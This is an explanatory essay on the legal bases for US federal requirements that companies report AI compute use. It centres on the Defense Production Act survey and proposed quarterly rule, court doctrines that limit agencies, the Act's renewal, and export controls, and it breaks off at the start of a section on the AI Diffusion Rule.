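# Legal bases for mandatory reporting of AI compute use: direct and indirect federal authority

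## What a compute report is and where federal power to demand one comes from

A compute report is a company's statement to a government about the processing power the company uses, owns or rents out for artificial intelligence. It might give the size of a training run (the process of producing an AI model from data), the capacity of a data centre, or the name of a customer who has rented a large number of chips. In the United States, the federal government has no general power to make rules for public safety, so a duty to report has to rest on a specific one. The choice of power affects who has to report and how easily a court or a new administration can end the duty.

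### Compute, FLOP and clusters

Compute, in the sense that matters here, is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI models. Some writers use the word more widely. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* (2026) applies "AI compute" to the whole infrastructure, including software, networks, data and buildings. (The Service is the office that researches policy and law for members of Congress.)

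Engineers measure a training run by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. They rate a machine by how many it can perform per second. A computing cluster is a set of networked machines that can work together on one training run, and its capacity is roughly the combined capacity of its chips.

A cluster's capacity and the length of a training run limit the total operations the run can perform. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ (a million billion) operations per second. Its capacity is then 10¹⁹ operations per second, and over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it could perform at most about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Real runs fall short of this maximum because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The company can still estimate the total before the run starts, because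 it knows the number of chips, their rating and the planned length of the run. This matters to a government that wants notice before training begins.

Regulators choose compute as the thing to report partly because it can be measured in this way and partly because large models need so much of it. According to the Congressional Research Service, some AI researchers have suggested that certain models perform better as developers increase model parameters, training data and computing resources for training. A data centre that mainly trains and runs AI models may need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can afford. The United States reportedly has over 5,000 data centres, many of which handle ordinary work such as websites, email and video, but analysts expected the five largest cloud companies alone to commit about $4.6 trillion to AI between 2022 and 2030. A reporting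 duty that applied to only a handful of firms could therefore cover a good deal of the country's AI capacity.

Large clusters are also hard to hide because they draw so much electricity. An advanced AI chip can use up to 1,000 watts, so the chips in the example above would draw about 10 megawatts. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026) attributes roughly half of a data centre's electricity demand to computing equipment and most of the rest to cooling. At that ratio, the whole site would need around 20 megawatts, which is the threshold in one pending federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. Other bills set the threshold at 50 or 100 megawatts. This range suggests that lawmakers have trouble distinguishing AI data centres from ordinary ones by power alone, and an electricity meter doesn't show what the chips are working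 on.

Compute also measures only what went into a model, which correlates with what the model can do, but with exceptions. A compute figure is a reasonable way to decide which companies should answer questions, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular model is dangerous.

Many AI developers rent the machines they train on from a compute provider, a company that owns or rents out chips and data centres. A government can therefore require reports from the developer, who knows what the model is for, or from the provider, who knows who rented how many chips and for how long.

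### Licences, records and reports

Governments can monitor an activity in several ways, which discussions of AI policy often conflate. A licence is permission that a person must obtain before doing something, such as driving. Record-keeping means holding information in case an official asks for it, as a shop keeps its receipts. Reporting means sending the information to the government, as an employer sends the tax authority each worker's wages for the year.

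Under a licensing system, officials can refuse a licence, and the activity then cannot lawfully begin. A reporting duty gives the government information but no power to block the activity, although officials may use the information to decide where to investigate. Under a pure record-keeping duty, the company keeps the data, and the government learns nothing until it inspects. Record-keeping carries the least risk of leaking an AI developer's trade secrets, but it may be too slow for a government worried about a training run that is already under way.

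The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes a full oversight regime as one in which the government would track and license both AI hardware and the creation of the most advanced models, and would also license the models' release. "Tracking" could involve records, reports or both. Some rules combine the two. For example, a know-your-customer rule requires a business to verify and record who its customers are, and it becomes a reporting rule as well once the business has to pass the names on.

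A government can ask companies to report voluntarily, but many may not respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* describes a pilot study in which the federal Energy Information Administration surveyed 50 data centres about their energy use and received 9 responses. The figures do not show why the other 41 did not respond, but an 18% response rate tends to make officials want a binding duty to report.

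### Why the federal government needs a specific power

American states have a general power to legislate for health, safety and welfare, which lawyers call the police power. A state can use it without pointing to any clause in the federal Constitution.

On 14 July 2026, New York paused state environmental permits for new data centres for up to a year while it wrote new rules. On 3 August, the governor of Texas ordered a pause on data-centre development until the state had audited every project waiting to connect to its main electricity grid. Bills in Congress would impose a similar pause nationwide, but Congress would need a constitutional power to do so.

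The Constitution gives Congress enumerated powers, and the Tenth Amendment reserves the rest to the states or the people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federalism-Based Limitations on Congressional Power* (2023). James Madison described the federal powers as "few and defined" and those of the states as "numerous and indefinite". A federal law that falls outside the enumerated powers is void, even if its aim is sensible, while one that falls within them overrides conflicting state laws.

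In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court applied this rule to strike down a federal ban on possessing a gun within 1,000 feet of a school. The ban had an obvious safety purpose, but the Court held that it exceeded Congress's power to regulate commerce. Ten years earlier, in *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority*, the Court had largely left such limits to the political process, reasoning that the states could protect their own interests in Congress. Judges have enforced the limits much more actively since the 1990s, so a company that objected to a federal duty to report compute use could expect a court to consider its argument seriously.

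### The powers to regulate commerce, to tax and to spend

Congress may regulate commerce among the states, and much of modern federal regulation rests on this power. It covers the channels of interstate commerce, such as the routes along which goods travel. It also covers the instrumentalities of commerce and the people and things moving in it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Regulate Interstate Commerce* gives the federal crimes of destroying aircraft and stealing from interstate shipments as examples. The power also reaches local economic activity that, taken together, substantially affects interstate commerce. Courts have interpreted this last category broadly. As Justia's *The Commerce Clause as a Source of National Police Power* explains, the test is whether Congress could rationally conclude that the activity affects interstate commerce, and the amount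 of commerce involved is not decisive. *Lopez* marks one limit on the power, and in 2012 five justices concluded that Congress could not use it to make people buy health insurance. Neither limit seems to give an obvious defence to a company that spends heavily on chips to sell AI services across the country.

**Taxation.** The Constitution places few limits on federal taxes: Congress may not tax exports, it must divide direct taxes among the states by population, and it must apply indirect taxes uniformly across the country. A tax also gives the government information, since the collector has to know who owes what. In August, the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published a white paper on a proposed data-centre tax. The tax would exempt small corporate IT departments if the business does not sell AI services or cloud computing, and small local operators that do not sell their services to the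 largest data-centre companies. To apply those exemptions, the government would have to learn a fair amount about who runs which machines for whom. However, a court may see such a tax as a regulation in disguise, an argument that the history of narcotics law illustrates in detail.

**Spending.** James Madison thought Congress could spend money only in support of its other listed powers. Alexander Hamilton thought it could spend for the general welfare more broadly, and the Supreme Court adopted Hamilton's view in *United States v. Butler* (1936). Congress can therefore pay for things it could not order. It can also attach conditions to the money if, among other limits, recipients have clear notice of the conditions and are not coerced into accepting them. A reporting duty could be one of those conditions, and the government can write a similar duty into its contracts when it buys AI services.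 However, a developer can avoid these duties by declining federal money.

The Necessary and Proper Clause also lets Congress pass laws that are appropriate means of carrying out its other powers. This power supports reporting duties, because the government usually wants the data for some other task, such as collecting a tax or regulating a market. Whether the reporting duty is lawful then depends on whether the task is.

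### Two questions for every case

Each case in the following sections raises the questions of whether Congress has the power to impose the duty and whether it has given that power to the agency that acts.

A federal agency has only delegated authority, which is power that Congress has given to the President or the agency by statute and that is limited to what the statute allows. When no law clearly lets officials demand the information they want, they tend to search older laws for one that might. In 2023, for instance, five senators and three representatives urged the Environmental Protection Agency to use its Clean Air Act authority in connection with data centres.

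The Institute for Law & AI did a search of this kind for AI and, in a memorandum, ranked existing authorities by their likely usefulness. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, ranks first, with export controls close behind. Copyright law and the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention are among the less promising candidates. The institute concludes that the government would almost certainly need new legislation to build a complete oversight regime, though existing laws might support parts of it.

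If an agency has exceeded its statute in imposing a reporting duty, Congress can pass a broader one. The problem is harder to fix when Congress itself lacks the power to impose the duty, because redrafting helps only if the duty can be based on a different power. If politics change, a president can usually withdraw a duty that rests on an executive order, but removing a statutory duty takes another act of Congress.

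The choice of power also determines how openly the government can pursue safety. With direct authority, it regulates the activity itself and states safety as the reason, as in the federal rule that new cars must have seat belts. With indirect authority, it attaches the duty to something else it controls, such as a tax, a contract or a grant. Congress created the national drinking age this way, by withholding part of the highway money of states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Indirect authority can avoid doubts about what Congress may regulate, but the duty then depends on the tax or money that supports it.

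A reporting duty may also undergo purpose drift, meaning that it comes to be used for something other than its original stated purpose. The Social Security number began as a way to record workers' earnings for their pensions, but banks, landlords and universities later used it to identify people. Compute reports collected to monitor dangerous models, for example, could later be used to plan industrial policy.

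### The Congressional Research Service on data centres

On 3 September 2026, the Congressional Research Service published a report on Congress's authority to regulate data centres. According to a summary by Legis1, the report identifies the commerce, taxing and spending powers as the main sources of that authority. Under the commerce power, Congress could directly regulate how companies design, site, build and operate data centres.

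Federal courts treat the internet as both a channel and an instrumentality of interstate commerce, as the Congressional Research Service's *Crime, the Commerce Clause, and the Internet* (2025) describes. Data centres perform vital functions in that network, so Congress's commerce power over the internet should arguably extend to them, but no court has directly ruled on this.

As a basis for compute reports, the argument fits a cloud data centre that serves customers online better than a cluster that spends months training a single model and serves nobody in that time. The argument from aggregate economic effects may better support a duty to report training runs, because it does not depend on whether the machines carry internet traffic.

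According to Legis1, the report's concerns are electricity, water and household bills. Bills before Congress would tax the electricity that data centres consume, or make certain energy grants depend on state regulators certifying that small customers are not paying for data centres' demand. Others would bar new AI data centres. If the commerce power lets Congress ban construction, it probably also lets Congress require compute reports, which are a lighter burden. But a demand for information can conflict with individual rights that a building ban does not affect, including the right not to incriminate oneself, which became a serious problem for federal firearms registration.

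According to the report, Congress also may not order state legislators or officials to carry out federal policy, so it could not instruct state utility regulators to collect compute reports. It could offer them money to do so, or require them to consider doing so within a set time. Congress could also override state rules that add to federal ones, which would matter to any state with its own AI reporting law.

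### The cases

The first cases are the Defense Production Act and export licensing, powers that the federal government already had when it turned to AI. The next are duties that Congress imposed or proposed directly, with a company-ownership law as the main precedent. The narcotics and firearms laws follow because they tied record-keeping and registration to taxes, and because courts tested them over many years. No court is known to have tested a federal AI compute duty. Energy disclosure, federal contracts and funding conditions then show what the government can obtain today through taxes and spending. The European Union comes last, as a comparison. Like the federal government, it has only the powers conferred on it, in its case by treaty, and it has used its power to harmonise the rules of a common market to require notice of large training runs.

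## The Defense Production Act survey of AI developers and computing clusters

In January 2024, the Department of Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the most powerful AI models. That September, it proposed permanently requiring companies to report large training runs and large computing clusters every quarter. This is the closest the United States has come to a general requirement to report compute use. Both measures rested on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950 so the Truman administration could meet the industrial demands of the Korean War.

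Most of the Act is about getting companies to make things. Three of its original seven titles remain in force. Under Title I, the President can require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Under Title III, the President can use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and other powers, including the power to demand information from businesses. Administrations have used the Act for purposes ranging from missile production to deliveries of baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

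### From the executive order to the proposed rule

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies a long list of tasks on AI. An executive order instructs officials but can't give them a power that Congress has withheld. Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require two kinds of report under the Defense Production Act.

One report came from companies developing, or intending to develop, what the order called dual-use foundation models. They had to describe their training activities, their security measures, and who owned and held the model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or faulty behaviour. The other report came from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, and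 had to disclose the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model partly as one that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Officials can't check that before the model exists, so Section 4.2(b) told the Secretary to set technical thresholds and keep them up to date. It also set interim thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for a training run, 10²³ operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster.

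The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls, issued its survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. Commerce disclosed little about it at the time. When the Institute for Law & AI wrote its memorandum on existing authorities, it found social media statements from the department but no public rule or notice.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It estimated that the survey would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. The thresholds exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time, so the rule was aimed mainly at the next generation of models.

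### Quarterly notices and follow-up questions

The proposed rule applied to any "covered U.S. person" who conducted a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or who acquired, developed or came into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. It also applied to any covered U.S. person who planned to do either within six months. The executive order had set the network threshold at 100 gigabits per second. The bureau left the biological models to a separate survey.

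Covered persons included US citizens and permanent residents, individuals located in the country, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. Universities could qualify as well as companies. The definition apparently would not have covered subsidiaries that American companies had incorporated abroad.

A company would first email the bureau a list of the activities it planned for the following six months. These notices would be due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The bureau would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete submission and 7 days to answer any requests for clarification, though it could ask for more time to answer those requests.

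Suppose a company decided in March to start a large training run in September. It would notify the bureau on 15 April. If the questions arrived on 1 May, it would have to answer them by 31 May, three months before training began. After the run, it would have to keep filing until it had affirmed for seven consecutive quarters that it had nothing to report.

The six-month outlook gave officials a chance to learn about a run before it started, but under the quarterly schedule, a run could also start before the company had to report it. A company that decided on 20 April to begin training in May would not have to tell the bureau until 15 July.

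The questions had to cover training activities, model weights, security, red-team results and other matters relevant to safety or national security. The bureau could also ask about other topics, because its questions "may not be limited to" those listed. It may have needed to do so for clusters, since the executive order required companies to report a cluster's location and computing power, but the rule's list included neither. The rule did not require compute providers to name their customers, and Commerce covered foreign cloud customers in a separate proposal.

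The rule did not state the size of any penalty. The Act sets a maximum fine of $10,000 for failing to provide information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A wilful refusal can also bring up to a year in prison, which may deter executives more than the fine. The Act bars officials from publishing the information companies submit unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence.

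### How many chips reach the thresholds

When the bureau wrote its proposal, many developers trained models on Nvidia's H100 chip. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common number format for training. The number of chips needed to reach the cluster threshold is therefore:

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 chips

The number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends on how the company counts operations. The bureau counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the industry usually does. It excluded sparsity, a technique that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and can double a chip's advertised speed. However, it did not specify a numerical precision. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so 50,000 chips might have been enough for a company that trained in 8-bit.

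If a cluster at the threshold achieves 40% of its theoretical maximum in a real training run, a level that engineers call 40% utilisation, it performs 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. The time it needs to reach the training threshold is:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The run could therefore start and finish between two quarterly notices. In the earlier example, a run that started on 1 May would finish around 30 May, more than six weeks before the company had to report it.

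A developer with 25,000 H100s would need about 116 days to perform the same number of operations. Its cluster would fall well below the cluster threshold, but the developer would still have to report the training run. Each threshold therefore covered some cases that the other did not. A company could have avoided the cluster duty by using fewer chips for longer, but that would not have reduced the number of operations in the run.

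Deciding what counted as one run was harder. The bureau defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including reinforcement learning after the initial training, but did not say whether to add the stages together. A developer that used 7 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training and 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would have crossed the threshold only if both stages belonged to the same run.

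If a developer rented 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a 29-day run would cost about $139 million, nearly 14,000 times the maximum fine. The threat of prison, the loss of government goodwill and bad publicity would probably have done more than the fine to make developers comply.

### What section 705 allows

The bureau relied on section 705 of the Act, which allows the President to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He may also "require such reports and the keeping of such records" by any person as may be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the Act. Congress specified that this power includes collecting information for studies of whether the US industrial base can support the national defence. In Executive Order 13603, President Obama delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to the bureau.

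These words give the President broad discretion, but the information must still serve the enforcement or administration of the Act. A general wish to know whether AI is safe isn't enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore argued that the defence industry would need powerful AI models, and that the government had to know who was making them and whether they were fit to use.

The bureau pointed out that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that more capable models could improve those products further. Officials could count the companies and clusters to judge whether to stimulate development. Information on safety testing would help them decide whether a model was reliable enough for military equipment, where a failure could kill people. They needed details of cybersecurity because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model the armed forces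 relied on. They also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities in case foreign governments or terrorists used similar models against the United States.

The duty therefore rested on indirect authority. The bureau could ask about safety only by presenting it as a question about defence supply. A product's reliability is closely connected to defence supply, but a model's ability to copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon is less so. The bureau argued that test results for those capabilities would show whether the government needed to invest in safer systems or ensure that companies had adequate safeguards.

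In public, officials emphasised risk more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the information vital for ensuring that AI systems are safe and reliable, can withstand cyberattacks and carry a limited risk of misuse. It called the January survey a pilot and linked the proposal to the bureau's long history of surveying defence industries.

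### The arguments over the text

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists questioned this use of the Act as soon as Biden signed the order. One argument was that the Act exists to increase production, while the order was meant to restrict AI. The Institute for Law & AI considers that argument legally dubious. The proposed rule did not prohibit anyone from training a model or require companies to wait for approval after sending notice.

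The argument would be stronger against a bolder use of the Act than collecting information, which is all that section 705 allows. The institute describes, for example, how the government might use its Title I power to allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met licensing conditions. That would use a law meant to speed up production to impose licensing on producers. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and the institute calls such a plan unprecedentedly aggressive.

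Critics also argued that the Act is for emergencies. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, wrote in its comment on the proposed rule that the government should not use the Act in ordinary times for purposes only loosely connected with defence production. But Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, points out in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024) that nothing in the Act's text limits it to encouraging defence production, and that its definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure.

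The rest of the Act supports him. Section 705 has no emergency condition, and Congress mentioned emergencies elsewhere in the Act where it wanted them to matter. For example, a national emergency lets the President skip some of the procedural steps for Title III funding.

Bullock's examples from practice are less helpful for establishing how much information section 705 lets the government collect, because they relied on other powers in the Act. Presidents used it to supply natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and to block Chinese purchases of US semiconductor companies. These cases do show that presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes well beyond weapons production.

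A third objection was that the 2024 rule would have collected information indefinitely, which both Bullock and the institute's memorandum acknowledge was unusual. Commerce had mostly used section 705 for "industrial base assessments", which examine an industry over a fixed period and end with a long report. It carried out one on artificial intelligence in 1994. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he remarked that even collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners.

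Bush's remark doesn't bind a court, and the section has no time limit. A power to require "reports" and "the keeping of such records" fits a continuing duty well. Congress singled out only one use, industry studies, and a study normally ends. But it wrote that the President's authority "includes" obtaining information for such studies, which suggests that they are one example of what the power covers.

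James Baker, a former federal judge, anticipated the dispute in a 2021 paper on using the Act to govern AI. According to Bullock, Baker predicted "challenge and controversy" if the government demanded information from private AI companies, but considered the section clearly written and the authority strong. On the text alone, Baker and Bullock seem to have the better argument. The novelty of a permanent reporting system matters more under two Supreme Court doctrines that limit federal agencies.

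### Loper Bright and the major questions doctrine

For 40 years, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, a rule known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, about ten weeks before the bureau announced its proposal. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. In that case, a fisheries agency within Commerce had required some herring boat owners to pay for the observers who monitored their catch, although the statute did not clearly say that owners had to pay.

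Congress can still give agencies discretion. The Court cited "appropriate" as an example of a word that leaves an agency some flexibility, and section 705 contains both that word and "in his discretion". Judges reviewing the AI rule would probably have decided for themselves what counts as administering the Defense Production Act, then given officials some leeway over which reports were useful for that task. Under this approach, the bureau's questions about computing capacity look fairly secure, but its questions about self-replicating models would have needed a more careful defence.

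The major questions doctrine is a second limit. When an agency claims a power of vast economic or political significance, courts look for clear authorisation from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to an Environmental Protection Agency plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. The next year, it used similar reasoning to reject the cancellation of about $430 billion in student loans. The Court is particularly suspicious when an agency claims a sweeping new power under an old statute.

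The AI rule imposed only minor costs. Even at $500 an hour, the 5,000 hours would cost a total of $2.5 million a year, spread across some of the richest companies in the world. The rule did not forbid or delay any training run. Section 705 also expressly mentions reports, whereas the statutes in the best-known major questions cases did not clearly mention the power the agency wanted.

A challenger would have countered that the bureau wanted to use a 1950 statute to set up permanent federal monitoring of the AI industry, with no fixed limit on its questions, while Congress was still debating whether and how to regulate AI. The result would depend on how the court defined the issue. Section 705 covers demands for reports from an industry that matters to defence, but the Act does not clearly address whether the President can supervise AI development.

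The narrower description fits the 2024 rule better, so the rule would probably have survived. It would have been more vulnerable if officials had used the questions to delay training runs or to pressure companies into changing them. There was also some doubt about whether the doctrine applied at all, because section 705 gives its power to the President personally. In cases over vaccine requirements for federal contractors, lower courts had disagreed about whether the doctrine covers powers given to the President.

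No court had to decide whether the rule was lawful. Bullock expected that only a company subject to the rule could challenge it, and the leading developers showed little interest in doing so. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer and better protection for sensitive data. OpenAI wanted standardised questions and a limit on how the government could use the answers. Neither objected to mandatory reporting in principle, perhaps because both had already promised to share similar information voluntarily.

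### How the reporting duty ended

Bullock thought the reporting requirements would last unless the next administration changed course. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he ordered agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his new AI policy.

The comment period for the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024. The bureau did not issue a final rule before Trump took office and is not known to have issued one since. A proposed rule is not binding, so the January 2024 survey remains the only known time companies had to answer.

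The revocation left in place section 705 and the older order that delegates it to Commerce. A future president could order another AI survey without asking Congress. The bureau would have to redraft the quarterly rule because the 2024 version took its definitions and part of its stated authority from the revoked order. It could reuse most of the mechanism, though. The bureau still surveys other industries. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried a Department of War announcement that the department and the bureau would survey about 500 manufacturers about obstacles to additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing.

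### The sunset clause

Section 705 depends on regular renewal. The Defense Production Act has had a sunset clause since 1950, and Congress has extended its provisions at least 53 times. Congress has usually acted in time, but the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again from October to November 2025.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the few provisions that continue during a lapse include sections 4514, 4557, 4558 and 4565 of Title 50 of the US Code, but not section 705 of the Act (section 4555 in the Code). Section 4558 lets the President approve voluntary agreements among companies for the national defence. During a lapse, the government could therefore still help AI developers to cooperate voluntarily but would lose its power to require reports from them.

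If the AI rule had been in force in 2025, the 15 October notice would have come due during the lapse, and a company could have argued that it did not have to send it. That notice would have covered plans up to the following April, so even a short lapse could have left officials with outdated information.

In November 2025, Congress extended the Act to 30 January 2026, and it later extended it again to 30 September. In August, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) proposed replacing that date with 11 December. The Congressional Record's *AGOA Extension Act* shows that the provision became part of a package that Congress attached to a bill about African trade.

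President Trump signed the package on 2 September according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), or on 3 September according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The Trucker's article also lists defence production among the extended programmes. The Act therefore remains in force until 11 December 2026.

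Government funding runs out on the same day. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicts that Congress will consider either a large year-end package or another temporary extension, possibly into January or March 2027. Short extensions are poorly suited to a reporting system that depends on years of comparable data. Under the 2024 proposal, a company that had finished its last large training run would still have had to file for seven quarters, much longer than any of the recent extensions.

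### The bill to renew the Act until 2031

Congress is also considering a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), which would extend the DPA to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 on 15 April 2026, but the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The bill would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000, both for anyone who refuses to provide information and for officials who wrongly disclose what companies have submitted. For the developer in the earlier example, even the higher fine would be less than 0.1% of the cost of the training run.

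H.R. 7688 would also restrict priority contracts under Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The critics who argue that the Act is for emergencies would then be right about that title. The Congressional Research Service describes no similar restriction on section 705. If Congress limited only the Title I power to emergencies, the government could argue that Congress meant to keep the information-gathering power in section 705 available at all times.

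Another provision would create a subcommittee on emerging technology to study how AI, semiconductors and other technologies affect the national defence. The subcommittee could come to use compute data regularly, which would give the bureau a better reason to collect it. However, the bill would not restore the AI reporting rule. Other bills from 2026 would instead use Congress's direct authority to give the government mandatory access to powerful models.

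### The widening meaning of national defence

The President can use section 705 only to administer the Act, and the Act's purposes depend on how it defines "national defense." Congress has gradually widened the definition, adding emergency preparedness in 1994 and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003. The definition also covers energy production, homeland security, space and any directly related activity. H.R. 7688 would add public health emergencies.

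Presidents have used this breadth for very different policies. The Biden administration invoked the Act for clean energy technologies, over the objections of some members of Congress. In April 2026, President Trump invoked it for natural gas and other energy projects. In 2025, the Defense Department had used it to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earth mining company, although the relevant section does not expressly mention buying shares.

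In October 2026, President Trump announced up to $150 million under the Defense Production Act for petroleum production, storage and logistics at refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The legal determination supporting the funding declared domestic petroleum production, refining and logistics essential to the national defence. It also waived some of the Act's requirements, according to the law firm Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026).

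The administration said this was partly meant to reduce fuel prices. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported that the country already produced 9.5 million barrels of petrol a day and used 8.9 million, and that experts doubted the money would lower prices much. But the wars involving Iran and Ukraine had disrupted oil shipments, and the Act's definition of national defense explicitly includes energy production. The determination may be lawful, and if so, it shows how broadly the Act can now be used.

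Later that month, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the most recent money was for a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the law as a general tool of economic intervention for presidents of both parties, one that relies on an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". Cato opposes most such intervention, but the law's recent uses give his description some support.

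These examples suggest how purpose drift could happen, although they involve spending and don't show that anyone has misused information collected under section 705. A broader meaning of national defence makes it easier to justify asking AI companies about their compute. It would also let officials use the answers for other ends, such as choosing which AI developers to subsidise.

The bureau had already included a version of this in its 2024 proposal, which listed deciding whether to stimulate AI development as one use of the reports. OpenAI's request for a limit on the use of its answers addressed a weakness in the Act, which restricts disclosure of what companies submit but does not reserve the information for safety. H.R. 7688 would stop the President from using the information to obtain sensitive personal data, but it would not limit the use of figures on chips and training runs. The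 bureau could have written a stricter limit into its rule, but a later administration could have removed it by amending the rule.

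## Export licences for chips and identity checks on foreign cloud customers

The Defense Production Act lets officials question American companies about their own computers if the answers serve the country's defence supply. The Commerce Department also has two powers that depend on a foreign connection. Export-control law lets it require a licence before an advanced chip leaves the country and make record-keeping and reporting conditions of that licence. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the President restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. In January 2024, the department proposed using IEEPA to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. Both powers are strong over cross-border dealings, but neither covers an American company that trains a model on its own chips in the United States.

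### How a licence produces information

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises export controls for national security and foreign policy reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which list more than 3,000 kinds of goods, software and technology. Anyone sending a listed item to a restricted destination needs a licence. The regulations still apply once the item is abroad, so a company may need a licence to re-export a chip from one foreign country to another, or for an "in-country transfer", which is a change in the chip's user or use within one foreign country.

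The bureau rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its rating is:

1,000 × 16 = 16,000

With 8-bit numbers, the chip performs twice as many operations on half as many bits, so its rating stays the same. The measure therefore avoids a problem in the bureau's 2024 reporting proposal, under which the number of chips that reached the threshold depended on the precision a company used. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), chips rated at 4,800 or more fall into the main controlled category, as do some rated at 1,600 or more.

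To get a licence, an exporter tells the bureau what it is shipping, to whom and for what purpose, and it must keep its records for five years. According to an advisory on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, officials mainly look at the parties and the risk that the chips will end up in China. The civil penalty usually applies even to unintentional violations, and its maximum is about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For an unlicensed shipment of 1,000 chips at $30,000 each, the maximum would be $60 million, compared with $10,000 for ignoring a Defense Production Act survey. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

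The bureau can also act quickly by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement without a public rule, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Nvidia received one on 26 August 2022 that took effect immediately and covered exports of certain chips to China and Russia. Nvidia redesigned its A100 and H100 chips to comply with the rules that followed, and the bureau restricted the new versions in October 2023.

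Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies usually use to challenge federal rules. An exporter can still argue that a rule violates the Constitution or is wholly outside the bureau's powers, but those claims are harder to win. The exemption makes it easier to impose new duties through export licensing, and easier for a later administration to change them.

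### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the bureau published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement for the most advanced chips worldwide. The rule also controlled the unpublished weights of some of the largest AI models.

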